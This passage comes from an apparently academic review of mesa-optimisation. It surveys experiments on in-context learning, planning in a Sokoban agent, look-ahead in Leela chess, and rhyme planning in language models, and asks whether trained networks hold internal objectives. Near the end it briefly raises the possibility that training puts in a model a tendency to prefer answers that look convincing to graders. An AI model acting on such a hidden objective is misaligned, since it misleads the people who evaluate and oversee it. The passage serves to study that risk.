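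Limited storage is probably not the whole explanation. Widening the larger network did not change its threshold. A network of its shape has about 1.6 million parameters, so at Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 5.7 million bits. The 32,768 tasks have 262,144 coefficients in total, which leaves more than 20 bits for each. The network also needs parameters to compare the tasks with the examples, but the coefficients alone would have fitted. Raventós and colleagues also tested a memorising predictor that used deliberately blurred versions of the tasks, and the transformer still outperformed it on new tasks.

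### Memory for what the network learns

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment with images. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels with a random linear transformation and shuffling which label went with which digit. The network saw a series of scrambled images with their labels and had to label the next one.

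As the number of tasks grew, the transformers went through three phases. With few tasks, they memorised the answers and gained nothing from the examples. With more, they used the examples to identify which training task they faced, but did not improve on new tasks. In the third phase, which required at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, they learned new tasks from examples, including tasks made from other sets of images. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary classifiers that saw one image at a time. The number of tasks these could handle grew only in proportion to their size, and they never generalised to new tasks.

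The table gives accuracy after 99 examples for systems trained only on tasks made from MNIST. Guessing would score 10%.

| Learner | New MNIST tasks | Clothing | Japanese characters | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% |
| Gradient descent on the weights | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% |

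Kirsch and colleagues conclude that such learners are limited mainly by the size of their accessible state (the memory available for the next prediction), not by their number of parameters. An LSTM's state has a fixed size, while a transformer's grows with each example.

How much state a learner needs depends on the task. A learner can fit a linear rule with eight inputs by keeping 44 running totals, however many examples it sees. Of these, 36 are for the products of the inputs with one another and eight are for their products with the output. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a linear fit to ten classes would need about 316,000 totals. Storing the 99 images themselves takes less space, at about 78,000 numbers. A tight limit on state could therefore prevent a network from learning in context, even while a limit on parameters discourages it from memorising. This agrees with Hubinger and colleagues'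 expectation that the ability to store intermediate results makes mesa-optimisation more likely.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Networks sometimes learn to generalise even though memorising predicts the training tasks better. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between how well each method fits the training data and how complex it is. They trained transformers on linear regression, on a classification task and on a game of predicting the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the earlier draws. In the urn game, the memorising predictor considers only urns from training. The generalising predictor uses the counts of the colours drawn so far, with a small amount added to each count.

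Wurgaft and his co-authors treat the network's output as a weighted average of these two predictors. The weight on each predictor depends on its loss and complexity, and shifts as training supplies more evidence. After they fitted the formula's three free parameters, it predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions they had not used for fitting. The formula did not require access to the transformers' own weights.

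The trade-off implies that a network trained on more tasks will take much longer to switch to memorising. Suppose that each memorised task adds 50 bits of complexity and that, with 100 tasks, memorising saves 0.1 bits per training sequence. The savings then make up for the extra 5,000 bits after 50,000 sequences. With 200 tasks, the extra complexity is 10,000 bits. Memorising also saves less per sequence, because the training tasks cover the range of possible tasks more densely, so knowing exactly which ones occurred is less useful. If the saving falls to 0.05 bits, the switch takes 200,000 sequences, four times as long for twice as many tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that the time to switch would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and found this in their networks.

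This is some of the best evidence for the general idea behind the compression argument, that networks can learn a compact method in preference to a more accurate but longer one. But the formula was fitted to behaviour, and it doesn't show that training involves measuring the length of a program. The compact method in the urn game also involves only counting, with no search.

### In-context learning that fades

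If the benefit of memorising eventually outweighs its added complexity, in-context learning should disappear with enough training. Singh, Chan and colleagues had already observed this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). They designed data on which a network could predict correctly either by using the examples in its input or by storing the answers in its weights. In-context learning appeared first and then gave way to stored answers, while the training loss kept falling. This happened with several network sizes and datasets.

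This can happen only if the network can store the answers. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) points out that if every input comes with new classes, a run of 200,000 batches of 2,048 inputs contains about 410 million different tasks, far too many for the weights to hold.

Hubinger suggested that longer training might strengthen a preference for simple algorithms and so favour mesa-optimisers, but in these experiments it had the opposite effect. The results better fit the toy model, in which any training that remains after the network acquires a general method tunes it for particular situations.

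Papers from 2026 disagree about whether enough tasks can prevent the fading or only postpone it. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that the generalising solution is approximately an unfinished version of the memorising one. Roughly, a network first learns broad statistics of the training tasks, such as their average and spread, and only later the details that distinguish one task from another. Until it learns those details, it treats new tasks much like old ones. On this account, a network can generalise without any bias towards general methods, because training has not gone far enough. It is limited by the information it has received from training rather than by its storage capacity.

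Raventós and colleagues had considered a similar explanation and found evidence against it. They trained their smaller networks for two million steps, four times as long as before, and the threshold did not move. Networks below the threshold approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, while those above it were still getting closer when training ended. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also proposes a critical number of tasks above which a network never switches to memorising. In its experiments on sequences of random symbols, the time before memorising began appeared to grow without limit near that number. One change to training sped up memorising when there were few tasks but did not affect how the general method was learned when there were many. This suggests two separate mechanisms, although the networks compared were trained on different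 numbers of tasks.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces both patterns in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. With ten training tasks, the model's error on new tasks eventually rises during training, while with 100 it falls steadily. No finite experiment can rule out a very late switch, and if the delay grows as fast as Wurgaft and his co-authors found, a slow switch would be hard to distinguish from no switch at all.

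### Whether these networks are mesa-optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches for options that score well on an internal objective. A single linear attention layer barely meets this definition, because it doesn't compare candidates or return to an earlier estimate to improve it. Von Oswald and colleagues note that its one gradient step, when it starts from zero, is also a form of kernel smoothing. The layer predicts a new output by adding up known outputs, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new input.

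The deeper networks have a better claim to being optimisers, because each layer takes the previous layer's result and further reduces the same error. The 2019 definition counts gradient descent as an optimiser when it trains a network, even though it follows a slope and doesn't list alternatives, so it would be inconsistent to exclude a network that takes several such steps internally. The objective is only partly replaceable, because the network fits a different rule when given different examples but always minimises squared error.

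This applies only where researchers have found evidence of the steps themselves. The experiments on the number of tasks show which predictor a network resembles, but not how it computes the prediction. A network could use a direct formula for ridge regression and play the urn game by counting, without step-by-step optimisation in either case. These experiments are good evidence that training on many varied tasks leads to general learning algorithms, but much weaker evidence that it leads to optimisers.

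Even the clearest cases optimise something quite different from the goals in the alignment argument. Suppose a network is given a month of temperatures and predicts tomorrow's. An inner optimiser of the kind von Oswald and colleagues found would adjust its estimate of the trend to fit the temperatures already in the input. It would not compare forecasts by their effects, such as whether a forecast of frost would lead someone to turn up the heating. The agent that seeks red objects in a maze, by contrast, chooses its movements by where they lead. A learned regression procedure could help such an agent estimate the effects of its actions, but the agent would still need a goal and a way to compare actions against it.

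## Experiments on search and planning inside networks

Several teams have looked for networks that learned to choose actions by where they lead, even though their designers gave them no planning procedure.

Good play alone doesn't show that an agent is planning, because a direct rule, like the one for Nim, can produce the same moves. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. It counts an agent as planning if the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reserves "search" for a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value.

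To test for search and planning inside a network, researchers try to decode candidate plans from its activity and see whether it repairs or drops the bad ones. They then alter a plan and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match. A mesa-optimiser would also need to represent an objective internally and use it to evaluate its plans.

### An agent that improves when it waits

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on four-box levels using rewards alone, without giving them a model of the game or a search procedure.

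Their most reliable network was recurrent. It had three layers, each of which applied the same small filters at every square of the grid, and it ran through all three layers three times before each move, with each run called a tick. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. An agent with a built-in mechanism for simulating future moves solved 84%.

Guez and colleagues then made the trained agent do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, whereas a simpler recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory didn't improve. An agent that only reacted to the current board wouldn't benefit from seeing the same board again. But the team deliberately judged planning by behaviour, so they didn't establish what the network did with the extra time.

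### Reading and changing the agent's plans

Bush and colleagues trained an agent with the same design and fitted linear probes to its memory. For each square, one probe predicted the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off it. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that a layer stored for that square, yet the probes did far better than similar ones that received the board itself.

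The predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Early in a level, several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the agent first formed a direct route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps (15 ticks), the decoded plans became steadily better predictions of what it later did.

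To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the agent's memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random patterns of similar size.

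| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Same, random patterns | Box's route | Same, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These levels were simple and hand-made, but in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on difficult levels from the standard set. Their probe for box movements predicted over 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. By altering the agent's plan for a box, they could redirect the box in at least one new direction in 82.5% of cases. Averaged over all the new directions, the success rate was only 49.3%, apparently because the agent tended not to follow an altered plan that would get the box stuck. This is some evidence that the agent evaluates plans as well as storing them.

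The same team also explained why waiting helps. Six extra waiting steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In levels that the agent could solve only with these steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. The trained agent sometimes gained time on its own by walking in a loop at the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Its plans improved faster during these loops than at comparable moments elsewhere. Forcing the agent to wait six steps removed about three quarters of the early loops, and agents trained with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty used that action instead of many of the loops.

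### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the mechanism through the network's weights. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, these numbers form part of a plan. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed to the right. The network builds a plan as follows:

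1. Filters that detect boxes and targets raise the values on nearby squares. This starts routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
2. Other filters extend each route one square at a time. The filters that continue straight on have larger weights than those that turn, so a route tends to turn only where it can't continue.
3. Walls and targets contribute negative values, which stop a route from running through them.
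4. If a route reaches a dead end, the extension filters carry the negative value back along it. The route weakens until an alternative can replace it.
5. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.
6. Further channels pick out the next move at the agent's position and pass it to the output.

Several interventions support this account. Erasing what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to there being more plan channels. To test the fourth step, the researchers made the negative value at a dead end positive. In one level, the network then planned a route straight through a wall. In a larger test, the change stopped the route from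 weakening in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and in 48.9% of cases in channels for the next few moves. Removing the connections behind the fifth step left two equally good routes active at once.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar plan channels and filters. In the main network, mutual suppression between directions appeared within the first 19 million of two billion training steps. This kind of planning therefore seems to develop often and early when this architecture is trained on Sokoban.

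### Whether the agent searches for the best plan

The agent lost 0.1 reward for every step during training, so a short route is worth more than a long one, but the strength of a route in the plan channels doesn't reflect its length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the network finishes planning it first. If a route grows by one square at each end in every round, a six-square route is complete after three rounds and a 12-square route after six.

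Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in 2025 by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left to fill and the shorter had two, it took the shorter. The network's criterion is therefore close to "the first strong route that connects", which matches the reward in ordinary levels but not in this artificial one. The researchers describe the difference as benign and conclude that the network is an agentic mesa-optimiser with an identifiable planning process and a learned value function.

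Members of the same team had been more doubtful a year earlier, reporting with low confidence that the agent did not perform search as they defined it. They had found no representation of each plan's value, and the extra time the agent needed for a level did not correlate with how many positions a standard search program examined.

This could instead mean that the network has learned local rules of thumb and applies them repeatedly. Extending a route, stopping at a wall and giving way to a stronger neighbour all depend only on nearby squares. The network never calculates the total reward of one complete plan and compares it with another's.

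But a conventional search can also consist of small local steps. The program that solves a maze by numbering its cells only looks from one cell to the next. Together, the Sokoban network's rules produce alternatives, eliminate those that fail and determine what the agent does, so the network fits Bush and colleagues' planning criteria well. Whether it also counts as search depends on whether the definition treats the strengths of competing routes as values. Wentworth and Vendrov's disagreement also depended partly on how search is defined.

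The evidence that the agent has an internal objective is weaker than the evidence that it plans. The squares marked as targets act as the goal, and the mechanism that extends routes is fairly general. The original network, trained only on 10 by 10 grids, failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15, but multiplying its recurrent weights by 1.2 let it solve them up to 25 by 25. A stronger test of whether the objective can be replaced would be to make the target filters respond to another object and see whether the agent plans routes to that instead. The researchers also can't yet explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, which is where an objective for the whole level would matter most.

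### Fewer levels and smaller networks

The studies that looked inside the Sokoban agents examined networks that already planned. They show that planning can arise from reward alone, but they do not establish why it did. Guez and colleagues varied two relevant limits, the number of training levels and the size of the network, but measured only performance.

The full training set has 900,000 levels. A typical solution is about 30 moves with four choices each, or 60 bits, so a list of all the solutions would take about 54 million bits. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has 1.29 million parameters. It could store about 4.6 million bits at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in transformers, which is less than a tenth of what the list would need. This fits the idea that scarce parameters lead to a general method.

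The results with fewer levels fit less well with the idea that networks learn general solutions mainly because they have too few parameters to memorise specific ones. The large network has room to store solutions to 10,000 levels, which would take only 600,000 bits. Yet when Guez and colleagues trained it on 10,000 levels, its success rate was only 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller network, with about 300,000 fewer parameters, the gap was 33.5 points. If a shortage of parameters were the main cause, the smaller network should have had the smaller gap. But the smaller network also did about a third as much computation per move, so the comparison can't separate the effect of storage from that of computing time.

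Another comparison is relevant to the earlier argument that search is easier to learn if the network uses the same weights in every round. A version with nine separate layers, run once per move, learned more slowly at first than three layers run three times. It eventually did about as well on the easiest levels and better on medium ones, solving 94% of them compared with 91.5%. One layer run nine times did worse. Sharing weights between rounds therefore sped up learning but wasn't necessary for good performance, although the nine-layer network could still carry its memory from one move to the next.

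### Looking ahead in chess

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network may have to learn its own search to play a game well without a built-in one. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero allows a partial test of this idea. Its network normally guides a tree search, but it can also choose moves without one, in a single pass, and then has a Lichess rating above 2600.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a chess-playing network without its tree search. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. The knight move looks bad unless one has foreseen the rook move, which is the third move counting both players' moves.

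The network is a transformer that processes each of the 64 squares like a word in a text, so researchers can examine the activity on each square separately. Jenner and colleagues slightly altered a position in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activity on one square from the altered position into Leela as it processed the original. If Leela looks ahead, the square where the third move will end should matter more than most, even though nothing has happened there yet.

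In the tenth layer, replacing the activity on the third move's destination square reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares, apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55. One attention head, a unit that moves information between squares, often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Blocking that connection, a single number among about 1.5 million of its kind, reduced the log odds by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. A probe could also predict the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

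This is strong evidence that the network uses information about a future move. However, Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle. They note that they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to later moves and to puzzles with an alternative line. The fifth move mattered in most types of puzzle, and a probe could recover some information about the seventh. Cruz also reports that disturbing the squares involved in one line often led the network to choose the other, as expected if it represented both. But the results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found was most important when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, and much less important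 otherwise. A general search procedure need not vary like this, so some of the apparent look-ahead may be learned tactics for particular patterns.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network can work out the right move and then play another. They applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The network's look-ahead worked much as it did in the puzzles it solved. Most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers changed the network's activity to counteract a late-layer preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

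These failures make it hard to describe the network as choosing whichever plan best serves an objective. The network has a second output that estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of the lost puzzles, that output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network played. The network could not have made this comparison in the single pass it used to choose a move, because evaluating each new position takes a separate pass. Still, the move it plays is not reliably the best one by its own estimate. The late layers seem to combine the result of looking ahead with heuristics that are usually sound.

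Leela was trained to predict the moves that a tree search favoured, so it may have learned to look ahead in order to predict a searcher. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could happen in systems trained on human choices. Vendrov had expected a network like Leela not to search when it runs alone. The evidence of look-ahead counts against the simplest version of that view, but the evidence that the network weighs up alternatives is weaker. All these experiments used essentially the same trained network, so they can't show whether a limit on its parameters, memory or training data favoured look-ahead over a larger stock of tactics.

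### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model trained to predict the next word may have reason to plan. For example, writing the second line of a rhyming couplet requires preparing for its last word several words in advance. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that they gave the model a first line ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activity contained representations of "rabbit" and "habit". By default, the line ended with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it ended with "a powerful habit".

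The change affected the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. A model that picked a rhyme only at the end of the line would not need "starving" to lead up to "rabbit". Later work calls the early choice of a rhyme "forward planning" and the choice of words that lead up to it "backward planning". *What's the plan?* (2026) measured both in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found evidence of implicit planning across that range.

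Other tests have found less planning, especially in small models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) altered rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line in the Qwen-3 models. In models with eight to 14 billion parameters, this changed the rhyme at the end of the second line. But the words leading up to the new rhyme made it no more likely than the original words did, so these models planned the rhyme in advance without choosing the earlier words to fit it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used linear probes and found information about the coming rhyme concentrated at the last word of the first line and at the line break. The signal at the line break also emerged only as models grew larger.

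*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for the same effect in small open models (up to about 2.6 billion parameters) and did not find it. Interventions at the line break almost completely controlled the next word but had no effect on the rhyme in 8,640 generated lines. The same interventions did change the rhyme when applied at the point where the model produced it, so these models seem to choose the rhyme when they reach it.

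This conflicts with the broad finding of *What's the plan?*, which included models with only one billion parameters. The studies used different models and measures, and a probe or a change in wording can suggest preparation where an intervention finds no stored choice. It is also unclear how far these findings extend beyond verse. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) found where small models committed to a rhyme, but could not run the same test on code or recipes because it found no equally distinct features for them. It attributes the clear rhyme features to the large amount of poetry on the web. The models may plan code in a form that this method can't detect.

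Even in Claude, the evidence for search is limited. "Rabbit" and "habit" are two candidates, and suppressing one leads the model to use the other, but the experiment doesn't show how the model compares them or whether it evaluates whole lines. The model could satisfy the constraints of rhyme and sense without search. A learned association between "grab it" and similar-sounding words could supply the candidates, and later layers could then fit the line to the strongest one.

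Of the limits in the compression argument, these studies varied only the number of parameters, by comparing models of different sizes. Planning was clearer in larger models, which have more room to memorise. If a shortage of parameters were the main cause of planning, it should have been clearer in smaller models. The result fits Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that small networks may be unable to represent the necessary algorithm. But larger models also do more computation per word and predict text better in general, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause.

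### Search in written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing before it answers can also search within that text, which none of these experiments tested. If someone asks for the cheapest train journey between two cities, the model can list three routes with their prices, rule out one because it has an impossible connection, and choose the cheaper of the other two. The text stores the candidates, their evaluation and the revision, so no single pass through the network has to hold them all or do more than one small step of the comparison.

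DeepSeek-R1, a language model whose reasoning abilities come mainly from reinforcement learning, sometimes stops partway through its reasoning and corrects itself. Bush and colleagues compare this to the way their Sokoban agent revises a plan. The similarity is suggestive, but written reasoning needs the same causal test as a decoded plan, because the model might have settled on an answer before it wrote anything. If an experimenter raised the price of the chosen route partway through the text and the model still chose it, the written comparison of routes would not have determined the answer.

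The objective is easier to replace here than in Sokoban or chess. If the request changes from the cheapest journey to the fastest, the same weights can run a different search. The model and its text together can therefore meet the definition of an optimiser while they work on the request. But a search for cheap trains doesn't reveal whether training has also put an objective into the weights, such as a tendency to prefer routes that look convincing to whoever grades the answer. Taufeeque and colleagues were confident about their Sokoban agent, but wrote in 2025 that it remains unresolved whether modern AI agents that appear to reason optimise a goal internally.

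Writing out its reasoning also gives the model more memory and more sequential steps. To test whether scarce parameters or varied training tasks push a model towards search, an experiment would therefore have to vary the number of parameters or the variety of tasks while keeping the permitted reasoning length fixed.
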